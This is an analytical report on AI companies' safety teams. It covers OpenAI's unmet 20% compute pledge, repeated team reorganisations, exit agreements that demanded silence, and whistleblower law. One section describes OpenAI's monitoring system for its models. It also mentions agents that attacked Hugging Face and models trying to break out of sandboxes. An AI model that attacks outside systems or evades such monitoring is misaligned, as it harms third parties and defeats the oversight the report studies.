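One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never made clear to the team how the 20% would be calculated. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The pledge covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would shrink as a share of the company's total as OpenAI bought more chips.

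Suppose OpenAI's compute can do 100 units of work in the first year and triples in capacity every year. The promised amount doesn't grow, because the pledge ties it to July 2023. The table shows the share of each year's capacity that safety research would get under the three readings. The figures for the last reading assume 1 unit a year for three years and 17 in the fourth.

| Year | Total capacity | 20 units a year | 5 units a year | Mostly in year four |
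|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

On the most generous reading, the team should have had 20% of capacity in its first year. Growth alone could not have reduced that share to 1% or 2% by the time OpenAI disbanded the team, after about ten months. If capacity rose smoothly instead of jumping once a year, 20 units a year would still have been about 8% of the total by then. Capacity would have had to grow tenfold in those ten months for the share to fall to 2%.

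The second reading comes much closer to the range the New Yorker reported. If OpenAI's compute grew smoothly, 5 units a year would be about 2% of the total after ten months, the top of that range. On the third reading, the share would be 1% from the start. So OpenAI could have given the team 1% or 2% of its compute and still been on course to keep its promise, if the promise is read narrowly.

However, Murati reportedly told Leike that the commitment had never been realistic, which doesn't fit well with that interpretation. If OpenAI's leaders had planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, she could have told him to wait for it. Her statement suggests that she didn't think there was a plan to deliver it.

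The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI can still technically devote the promised compute to the problem, though not through the original team. In the example, this would take 0.6% of its compute in the final year. Compute provided that late may allow experiments on better models, but it doesn't help the research that the team had to abandon in 2024.

### What witnesses said under oath

Several of the people involved testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

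The reported testimony is some evidence of OpenAI's priorities but doesn't settle how much compute Sutskever's team got. He testified that his team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Rosie Campbell, who worked on a different safety team, said the company had become less focused on research and more on commercial products during her years there. Piedmont Exedra reports that, under cross-examination, she accepted that commercial AI products needed a lot of computing power, but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

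Murati would have been the most useful witness on the pledge, since she helped decide on the team's requests and reportedly called the commitment unrealistic. But *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) highlights the part of her deposition about whether Altman misled her on a safety review. The 1% to 2% figure therefore still depends on what people told journalists.

### What is known about other companies

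OpenAI's case is well documented partly because the company named a percentage. The evidence on Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI is much thinner and mostly concerns staff numbers and written promises.

By Glass.ai's disputed estimate, which left out Meta, safety staff make up a little over 3% of the workforce at OpenAI and the other three companies. Even an accurate count would be a poor guide to how much compute safety teams get. The Superalignment team had about 25 people left when OpenAI disbanded it, and a year earlier many readers had believed it was entitled to a fifth of the company's computing power.

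Unlike OpenAI's pledge, the promises about resources in Anthropic's policy and the European Union's code don't specify an amount. A safety team that received 1% of the compute therefore couldn't easily show that its employer had broken its promise.

This makes it hard to rank the companies. OpenAI looks bad because it made a promise specific enough for journalists to check. A company that never names a figure avoids that criticism, whether it gives its safety researchers more than 2% or much less. Although the Superalignment case is strong evidence about one team over ten months, it is weak evidence about the industry.

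### Monitoring and security work in 2026

By 2026 OpenAI was spending a good deal of compute on a different kind of safety work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it slowed some of its training and expanded the system that watches its models for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine what the model did, including whether it tried to steal data or defeat a safeguard. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI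 expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model rather than training it. The 2023 pledge was also 20%, but of a different total. If monitored inference takes up 30 of a company's 100 units of compute, monitoring it requires 6 more units, not 20. The compute needed for monitoring also varies a lot between workloads. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to all tool use by outside customers' copies of Astra, at what it calls a "significant compute cost".

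Even 6% would be several times what the Superalignment team reportedly got. But researchers can't decide how to use this compute, so it isn't a research budget. Suppose a company runs a model on 1,000 chips and monitors it with 200 more. An alignment researcher wants to train a small model to deceive people, to test whether her methods would detect it. She can't borrow the 200 chips without turning off the monitor. If the company runs the model half as much next month, the monitor needs only 100 chips, but she gets the other 100 only if someone decides to give them to her.

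Monitoring also relies mostly on existing methods. It can catch a model that tries to break out of its sandbox, and the records may help researchers, but someone still has to work out why the model tried and how to train the next one not to.

On the other hand, monitoring is a form of scrutiny, and a company that wanted less of it would be unlikely to pay for a system that can interrupt its own training runs. OpenAI has also given safety and alignment work priority as it moves paused research into more secure computing environments, which is a real advantage over other research teams while chips are idle. OpenAI says it is investing "aggressively" in alignment research too, but it gives no figure, just as Brockman gave none for the compute behind Astra.

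Companies reassigned staff as well as compute. In 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and OpenAI moved many of its production engineers to security. These moves probably made both companies safer in some respects, but neither gave testers or reviewers more freedom to object. Fixing access controls doesn't involve checking whether a model is too dangerous to release, and reliability work can simply mean keeping the service running for customers.

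Management also has more selfish reasons to pay for monitoring and security than for research like the Superalignment team's, which concerned systems that didn't exist yet.

### Whether compute depended on softer scrutiny

None of these accounts describes anyone offering a safety team compute in return for milder findings, or threatening to take compute away because of harsh ones. The Superalignment case is mainly one of subordination, since OpenAI promised the team compute and then withheld it.

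The company may still have benefited from the promise. If Leike is right that it was an effective retention tool, some researchers stayed because of compute that never came. That is a kind of exchange, and a bad one for the researchers, but they traded their continued work rather than their silence. The shortage hardly made Leike more agreeable. He complained to Murati, then resigned and criticised the company publicly.

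In her reported reply, Murati put a kind of pressure on him to stop asking for chips, but nothing in the account suggests that she asked him to say less about the dangers of OpenAI's models.

The team's experience after November 2023 is more suggestive. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever had sent OpenAI's independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and he thought they should dismiss him. Sutskever voted to fire Altman that month, but Altman was soon back in charge. Five of Kahn's sources said the team had more trouble getting compute after that. If OpenAI's leaders were punishing the team for Sutskever's actions, this would be a real example of the penalty the team lead feared when she rationed her objections, although Sutskever had objected to the chief executive's conduct and not to a model.

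But Kahn's report supports other explanations at least as well. His sources said Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute. Sutskever never returned to work after Altman was reinstated, so the team may have received less compute simply because nobody powerful was asking for it. Another source disputed the timing, saying the team had been short of compute from the start.

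Even the explanation that involves no punishment should worry people who think dependence weakens scrutiny. It implies that the team's compute depended on one man's standing with management, which he lost after challenging the chief executive. Another safety lead could easily conclude that it is safer not to challenge the chief executive, whether or not anyone at OpenAI intended that lesson.

OpenAI's records could probably distinguish between these explanations. If its leaders started refusing flex requests from every research team that winter, the likely cause was a shortage of chips. If refusals rose only for Superalignment, the team had either lost its advocate or angered the people who set its budget, and the messages explaining each refusal might show which.

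## Whether separate safety teams last

In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team about ten months after creating it. If safety teams usually close that quickly, protecting their budgets and reporting lines does little good. But companies merge and close teams for many reasons, and the work sometimes continues elsewhere.

### OpenAI's teams

Since 2023, OpenAI has had at least four separate groups working on safety or on the company's wider mission.

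| Group | Task | Lifespan | Where the staff and work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI more intelligent than people | July 2023 to May 2024 | The wider research group |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Until October 2024 | Partly to the chief economist, otherwise unspecified |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's stated mission | September 2024 to February 2026 | Other teams |
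| Preparedness | Testing models for catastrophic risks | From 2023, disputed since July 2026 | Separate leads for each kind of risk |

The Superalignment team had the best connection to OpenAI's leadership, through Sutskever, but it did not outlast his time there. OpenAI said moving the remaining researchers into its wider research group would help it reach its safety goals, and gave much the same reason for a larger reorganisation two years later.

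Miles Brundage's AGI Readiness team also ended when he left OpenAI in October 2024. He said that part of its work would go to Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist, but he didn't say what would happen to the other staff, as Fortune (2024) pointed out. An economist can study how AI affects jobs, but telling executives that they aren't ready for the system they are building is a different task. It is unclear whether OpenAI gave that task to anyone else.

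Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported the end of the Mission Alignment team. OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist". The company called this routine reorganisation. Achiam resigned about five months later. The team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Gizmodo suggests that it was Superalignment's successor, but nothing public shows that it tested models or reviewed launches, so its closure is weak evidence about scrutiny.

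### The July 2026 reorganisation

OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who was already head of alignment and a vice president of research. Mark Chen mentioned the faster pace of training in a memo and wrote that "release cycles have come down greatly", according to PYMNTS.

Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left as this happened. He had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and took over safety systems in 2024, when Lilian Weng left to co-found another AI company. His work covered alignment and the tests for dangerous capabilities, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head while OpenAI looked for a permanent head.

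Jain reports to Glaese, so the head of safety is now two steps below Chen. It is hard to say how much independence this took away, because OpenAI has said much less about the old reporting line than about the new one.

Wired had reported the memo by 10 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, so the reorganisation can't have been a punishment for anything safety staff said about the attack. OpenAI then had to deal with the attack while its safety staff were changing managers. In mid-August, Axios cited another Wired report that the teams aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation.

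### The dispute over Preparedness

Preparedness matters more here than the other teams because OpenAI's safety framework depends on the testing it did. It also had trouble keeping a leader. Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor, ran it from 2023 until mid-2024, when OpenAI reassigned him to work on AI reasoning. Other researchers left the team soon afterwards, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*.

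Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, a later head of Preparedness, stepped down in spring 2025 to become an intern on a team applying AI to healthcare. He explained that he had been a manager since 2009 and missed writing code. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company had recently put "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group". After that, Preparedness could still test models, but the group decided what to recommend.

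In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness at a salary of up to $555,000. *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026) reports that the company hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February. Altman called him "by far the best candidate" he had met for the role. OpenAI doesn't seem to be preparing to neglect the team, since it could have hired someone cheaper and more complacent.

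On 17 August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and given responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. A spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports the same answer from OpenAI. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by the next day, when The Next Web updated its article.

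Both sides accept that OpenAI has divided the work by subject, so they may be describing the same arrangement and disagreeing about whether to call it a team. If a hospital closed its infection control department and gave each ward its own infection nurse, all reporting to the head of nursing, it would still have people preventing infections, though the department's former head would be right that the department no longer existed.

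Knowing whether Preparedness still has a head would help establish whether OpenAI disbanded the team. Engadget reported in July that it had one, but after OpenAI's denial in August, Engadget understood that Scandinaro no longer held the post (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI Reportedly Disbanded Its Preparedness Team As Part Of A 'Streamlining' Process*). If he has no successor, the lowest-ranking person responsible for all the catastrophic risks together is Jain, who also runs the rest of safety. Greg Brockman's defence of the new structure also fits a real change better than a misunderstanding. However, "disbanded" may suggest that the work has stopped or that people have been fired, and The Next Web found no sign of either.

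Madry's return to OpenAI in October 2026 doesn't settle the matter. He had left in May and came back at the request of the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). They plan to work on how fast AI is advancing and how that should affect OpenAI's strategy. This gives a former head of preparedness direct access to the company's most senior scientist, which could be worth more than a team. But neither man said what Madry's formal role would be, and their posts don't indicate that he will run the tests for dangerous capabilities again.

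### Other companies

Older cases at other companies mostly concern ethics teams rather than AI safety teams, but they show what happened to staff whose job was to find problems with their employer's technology.

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. Gebru lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell, citing breaches of its code of conduct, and put the team under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, as part of a new organisation for responsible AI. The team survived, so measuring only how long teams last would miss the loss of both its leaders and the change in who it reported to.

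Microsoft had an ethics and society team of about 30 people in 2020, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. In October 2022 it moved most of them to other teams, leaving about seven. An executive told the team that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft eliminated the remaining jobs in March 2023, during much wider layoffs. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes rules for the whole company, but lost some of the people who helped product teams follow them.

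Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most of the staff moved to the group building generative AI products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta said this would bring them closer to the development of its core products. OpenAI's executives made the same case for integration in 2026.

Former xAI employees told reporters early in 2026 that there was little safety work left at the company. People who leave are not neutral witnesses, but their description is consistent with the Future of Life Institute's finding that xAI's framework doesn't establish who makes safety decisions.

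The safety teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have been more stable. DeepMind had a team doing technical safety research by 2018, and the work continued through the company's merger with Google Brain in 2023 and a further reorganisation in 2024. Anthropic announced Evan Hubinger's alignment stress-testing team in January 2024, and he still runs it. Its job is to look for flaws in Anthropic's own methods, so its work is closer to a check on the company than most alignment research is. The team has lasted longer than Superalignment and Mission Alignment did.

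These examples show that a safety team doesn't have to disappear within a year or two. They are weaker evidence that a team independent of development can last, because most safety researchers at both companies work within the research organisation. OpenAI has now put its safety researchers in its research organisation too. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officers have also come from the people building the models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the job from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, in October 2024. The contrast with OpenAI may also be partly due to journalists following its reorganisations much more closely.

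### Whether OpenAI simply reorganises everything

OpenAI's teams may be short-lived whatever they work on. In the weeks around Heidecke's exit, the company also lost its chief revenue officer, who had been there less than a year, and its former chief operating officer. A source told Axios that this was an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. ETV Bharat reports that some employees see the repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability. That is worrying, but it doesn't suggest that anyone is targeting safety staff.

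The best comparison is with OpenAI's robotics work. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* that the company wound down this work in 2020, rebuilt it in 2024 and dismantled the team again in November 2026. The research went to Chen and the rest to Brockman. Altman had told staff to drop "side quests" before a possible stock market listing. The second robotics team lasted about two years, a little longer than Mission Alignment, and much of its work moved under the same executive as safety.

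The closures are more suspicious if OpenAI rarely closes teams in general. Suppose a company breaks up a third of its teams each year regardless of what they do. A new team then has a 44% chance of lasting two years, and if the company sets up three safety teams, there is about a 17% chance that all three will close within two years. If it breaks up only a tenth of its teams each year, that chance is below 1%. OpenAI hasn't published its own rate. The calculation also exaggerates how unusual the closures are, because it leaves out safety groups that survived and so never made the news.

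OpenAI said it no longer needed a separate robotics organisation because its general models could handle the tasks. Safety testing is different because much of a separate team's value lies in its independence from the people who train the model, an independence that robotics engineers don't need. A reorganisation that treats the two alike may weaken scrutiny even if nobody intends it to.

### Whether the changes look like capture

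If OpenAI's leaders had wanted a more compliant safety organisation, a team would probably have lost its leader, its resources or its place in the company after producing an unwelcome finding. This happened to Google's Ethical AI team, though Google disputes the reason, and nothing suggests that the team gained anything in return. None of OpenAI's closures of safety teams is known to have followed a finding about a particular model. Gizmodo, which is critical of OpenAI, accepts there is no direct evidence that Heidecke left because the company was cutting safety procedures to launch faster.

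OpenAI's promotions are also some evidence against this explanation. Glaese ran alignment, and Jain had already led safety teams. A company selecting for people who think the dangers are exaggerated would probably have promoted other people. But a committed safety researcher can become more accommodating once she is also responsible for the research schedule.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October, write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly after the July reorganisation, until the week the three were fired. They had a reason to stress this openness, since they were arguing that their own conduct was normal at the company. But people with such a serious grievance against OpenAI would have been quick to mention it if the reorganisation had silenced them.

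The integration explanation has only modest support. Chen gave it at the time, the known staff moves were transfers, not layoffs, and each kind of catastrophic risk still has a named owner. But OpenAI has not published an example of a model that changed because safety staff moved closer to it. Its reason for moving them was speed, the same reason Microsoft's executive gave in 2022, a few months before Microsoft eliminated the rest of the team.

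### What would distinguish them

The announcement of a transfer shows where people went on the first day. What they are doing a year later matters more.

Suppose Preparedness had 30 people in June 2026, and all of them kept their jobs when OpenAI divided the team's work. Each now has a manager with other priorities. If one in ten moves to product work every quarter and nobody replaces them, about 13 will still be testing for catastrophic risks after two years. The staff doing this work will have shrunk by more than half without an executive deciding to cut it or a closure for journalists to report. A separate team loses people too, but its head would notice the vacancies and ask to fill them.

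The safety team's chips could also be divided among larger groups. A separate team can complain when its 600 chips are cut to 400. Once three larger groups hold the chips, a decline in the hours spent on dangerous-capability tests won't show up unless someone records those hours.

The right to object is harder to measure. A cyber tester might once have taken a worrying result to the head of preparedness, who could bring it to the Safety Advisory Group. Now the result goes through her subject lead. It would help to know whether she can still send it to the group if her lead disagrees, and whether anyone has done so since July.

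If integration is working, roughly 30 people should still be doing these tests, with at least as much compute and the same access to the committee, and they should be changing models earlier. If OpenAI just reorganizes often, safety staff should lose people and compute about as fast as other research groups do. If the safety staff have been captured, they would lose resources or access while comparable groups kept theirs, and the losses would tend to follow unwelcome findings. OpenAI could publish the staff numbers and the share of compute without revealing anything about its models. The record of who objected, and what happened to them, would probably have to go to an outside auditor.

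OpenAI's safety committees have lasted better than its safety teams. The Safety Advisory Group dates from the first safety framework and the directors' Safety and Security Committee from May 2024, and the three fired researchers addressed their letter to both. Committees use few resources, so management has little to gain by closing them, and OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general also protect the directors' committee. No similar promise is known to protect the people who run the tests, so management can break up their team and keep the committees that read its reports.

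## Whether safety staff can dissent, publish and leave

Breaking up a safety team does less harm if its members can still object to a launch, publish their findings, and resign and explain why. But for several years OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and threatened to take back equity they had already earned if they refused. This is the closest documented case to an AI company paying for silence.

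### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, which vests (becomes theirs) as they work there. People who leave a technology company normally keep their vested equity. At OpenAI, they had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep it, according to a separation letter that Vox obtained and Hasnain quotes. They also had to accept a lifelong ban on criticising the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would violate it, according to Vox's first report, which Willison (2024) quotes. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and later spoke out, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars. Some people had only a week to decide, according to Gizmodo.

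Vox published that report on 17 May 2024. Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision but should have (Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his post). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it only about a month earlier. But Vox then obtained documents with both men's signatures, including one Altman signed in April 2023, according to Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024).

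Altman may have signed it without reading it. But Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a declaration filed in Musk's lawsuit that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew, Fortune (2025) reported. By then, Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor.

Altman and other executives answered staff questions about the contract on 22 May. The next day OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It removed the wording from its exit contract and released most former staff from the promise not to criticise it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Former staff remained bound by that promise if the company had also promised not to criticise them. All former staff still had to keep OpenAI's secrets.

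Anthropic had put similar clauses in some of its severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that it was removing them. That October, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy that no such clause would stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly or revealing that the clause existed.

### What the agreements bought

OpenAI's agreements with departing employees stated in writing that a payment depended on silence. That is much closer to an explicit bargain than anything known about the Superalignment team's compute. But employees who signed only kept money they had already earned, so the agreements were really a threat to take it away.

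The promise also had little to do with safety teams in particular. Its terms applied to departing staff in general, including people who had never tested a model. The equity was their personal pay, and no team got more compute or autonomy because someone signed. By the time the promise took effect, the person who signed it was no longer reviewing launches.

The agreements could still have weakened scrutiny inside the company. Part of a safety researcher's leverage comes from being able to resign and tell people why, and she has much less of it if telling them could cost her $2 million. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly that much when he left OpenAI and refused to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The company backed down after the press coverage, so he kept his equity.

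However, the clause could only have led employees to soften their reports if they knew about it. Leavers weren't allowed to mention the agreement, so many of their colleagues probably learned about it the same week OpenAI began to withdraw it. That limits how much the agreement can explain about the behaviour of safety staff before May 2024.

Altman's point that OpenAI never took back any equity is less reassuring than it sounds, because a company doesn't need to carry out a threat that already keeps people quiet. The people who signed and kept quiet never found out whether OpenAI would have taken their equity.

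### Permission to publish

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former research scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. The company was most reluctant to publish work that could help competitors or that made its Gemini models compare badly with others. One employee said the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because releasing it might look hostile to OpenAI.

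A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security weaknesses. The person said the changes spared researchers from spending months on work the company would never approve, and that DeepMind still published hundreds of papers a year.

OpenAI's economists had a similar complaint. In December 2025, Wired reported that the company had become more guarded about publishing research on the economic harm AI might do, such as job losses, and that at least two economic researchers had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message to colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Kwon responded in a memo to staff that OpenAI should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them. A spokesperson said that the team's analysis was rigorous and its scope had grown.

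Some limits on publication are reasonable. A paper that explains how to get a model to design a pathogen shouldn't appear before the company has fixed the problem, and no company wants to give its training methods to competitors. But holding a paper back because it is unflattering reduces scrutiny, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason applied.

Neither report shows a team trading scrutiny for autonomy. If the reports are accurate, the researchers lost some of both, which fits subordination better. The reports also aren't mainly about safety staff. DeepMind's rules covered its researchers in general, and OpenAI's economists don't decide whether a model is safe to release.

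### Employees who dissent and stay

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns, and that whistleblower laws were little help because many of the risks they feared weren't illegal. The letter contained few specific allegations, and Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* gives the confidentiality agreements as a possible reason.

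The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously. They did so only weeks after the company had withdrawn its threat to people's equity, so they evidently still thought it was risky to criticise OpenAI openly.

By 2026 some serving employees were speaking much more openly. Staff signed another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July. In September, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic called the AI companies' conduct a gamble with people's lives, and his colleague Evan Hubinger publicly replied, "Jacob is correct here", according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). In the same exchange, Hubinger estimated the risk of human extinction at one in ten. Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic a month later, also said that current models are not an extinction threat and that the company was trying its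 best.

A senior engineer at a carmaker would be unlikely to say anything similar, and Anthropic deserves some credit for that. But Hubinger was describing a danger that Anthropic's leaders also talk about, which is probably much safer for an employee than asking them to postpone an imminent launch.

### Dismissals after dissent

Several people at OpenAI have lost their jobs after raising concerns, and each time the company has given a different reason. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the Superalignment team, wrote the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, saying he had leaked information. He said the leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers for feedback, and that the company had told him the memo was a major reason for his firing. OpenAI said the concerns he raised hadn't led to his firing.

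In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. That October OpenAI fired three researchers, two of whom blame their contact with outside evaluators.

These cases don't prove retaliation. People who raise concerns can also break rules, and a company with thousands of employees will sometimes fire a critic for unrelated reasons. The company may also be unable to defend itself fully without revealing private information. But even without proof of retaliation, these cases may make other staff more careful about raising concerns.

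### What people said when they resigned

Resignations get a lot of attention, but many people who resign in alarm don't work on safety, and those who do often say little about particular decisions.

When Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, left OpenAI in October 2024, he wrote that the company's limits on what he could publish had become too much. He accepted that some limits are reasonable in industry, and had helped write OpenAI's own. He also wanted to be less biased, since he found it hard to be impartial about an organisation while working there every day. This is an unusually direct first-hand account of implicit dependence, and he didn't accuse anyone of asking him to soften his views.

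Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, left in February 2026 with plans to study poetry. His farewell letter warned that the world was in peril from a series of crises, including AI. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and in the organisation, which faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. He didn't describe a launch that should have been stopped or a suppressed finding.

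Jacob Coxon, the colleague Hubinger agreed with, reached by far the largest audience, with more than 115 million views of his posts on X within two days. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and was not on the safety staff. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) refers to what he saw in three years at Anthropic, but he spent most of that time at OpenAI. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, and left two months before any of his equity there would have vested.

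Coxon accused both companies of racing irresponsibly towards AI that improves itself. He wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them and felt they had to get there first because nobody else would be responsible. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared it would, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. Anthropic had recently said it was taking steps to put safety before speed when the two conflict, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*.

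Coxon's resignation, the most famous of 2026, is evidence that a well-informed person found the AI race intolerable. Coxon didn't claim that Anthropic's safety staff had become less critical of the company, and the resignation isn't evidence that they had.

He did say that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears in the press to sound sensible and express them more strongly in private (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears*). If he is right, even alarming public statements may understate what insiders think. But people can soften their language so that the public takes them seriously, without any pressure from an employer.

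Coxon also said he no longer had anything to gain from talking up Anthropic's value, although he still owned a stake in OpenAI. Colleagues who stay and hold shares do have a financial incentive to talk up the company, whatever the terms of an exit agreement.

### What the law protects

Companies have their own channels for complaints, such as OpenAI's hotline, which accepts anonymous reports. These channels are useful when a manager is hiding a problem from executives, but less so when the complaint is about the executives. Anonymity also gives little protection in a small team. If only three people ran a test, a manager who receives a complaint about it can guess who wrote it.

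Legal protection for people who take a concern further depends heavily on who they are and what they report.

| Law | Who it protects | Which warnings qualify | Who may receive them |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with authority to investigate |
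| EU whistleblower directive, with the AI Act | Workers, former workers and contractors | Breaches of the AI Act | The company's own channel or the authorities, and the public in limited circumstances |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed US law) | Current and former employees and contractors | AI security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law on AI, or failure to respond to a specific danger | Managers, Congress, the Justice Department |

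California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, matters most in practice because OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco. It forbids developers of the largest models from punishing covered employees for a protected warning, or from using contracts to prevent one. The biggest of these developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give the person who reported a problem monthly updates on their response.

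The law also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that her warning contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This would help employees in cases like the three at OpenAI, where each side gives a different reason for the dismissal.

But SB 53 covers few warnings. A "catastrophic" risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a tester warned that a new model could help criminals steal $300 million from hospitals, SB 53 wouldn't protect her unless the company had also broken the law's other rules, for example by misleading the public about its safety tests. As a pretraining researcher, Coxon would probably not have counted as a covered employee. The law also doesn't protect warnings made to journalists, readers of X or outside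 evaluators, even though these evaluators are supposed to rely on insiders to tell them where to look.

The European rules protect more kinds of workers but cover only breaches of the law, and they are of little use to someone who works in California. Google DeepMind's staff in London are instead covered by British law, which can protect a warning that someone's health or safety is in danger even when nothing illegal has happened.

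The United States has no federal law of this kind for private AI companies. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protection, give the example of an employee who foresaw that OpenAI's agents might break out of their test environment and told the government. It is unclear whether federal law would protect her, because its "substantial and specific danger" standard covers only government employees, and most private-sector protections apply only to reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing.

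Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend that standard to AI companies. An employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back and double her lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. He tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending that November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still negotiating.

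A third proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower protections. For three years, it would also override state laws on the development of AI models (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Depending on the final wording, AI employees could gain federal protection but lose some of the protection California gives them.

### Why staff might keep quiet anyway

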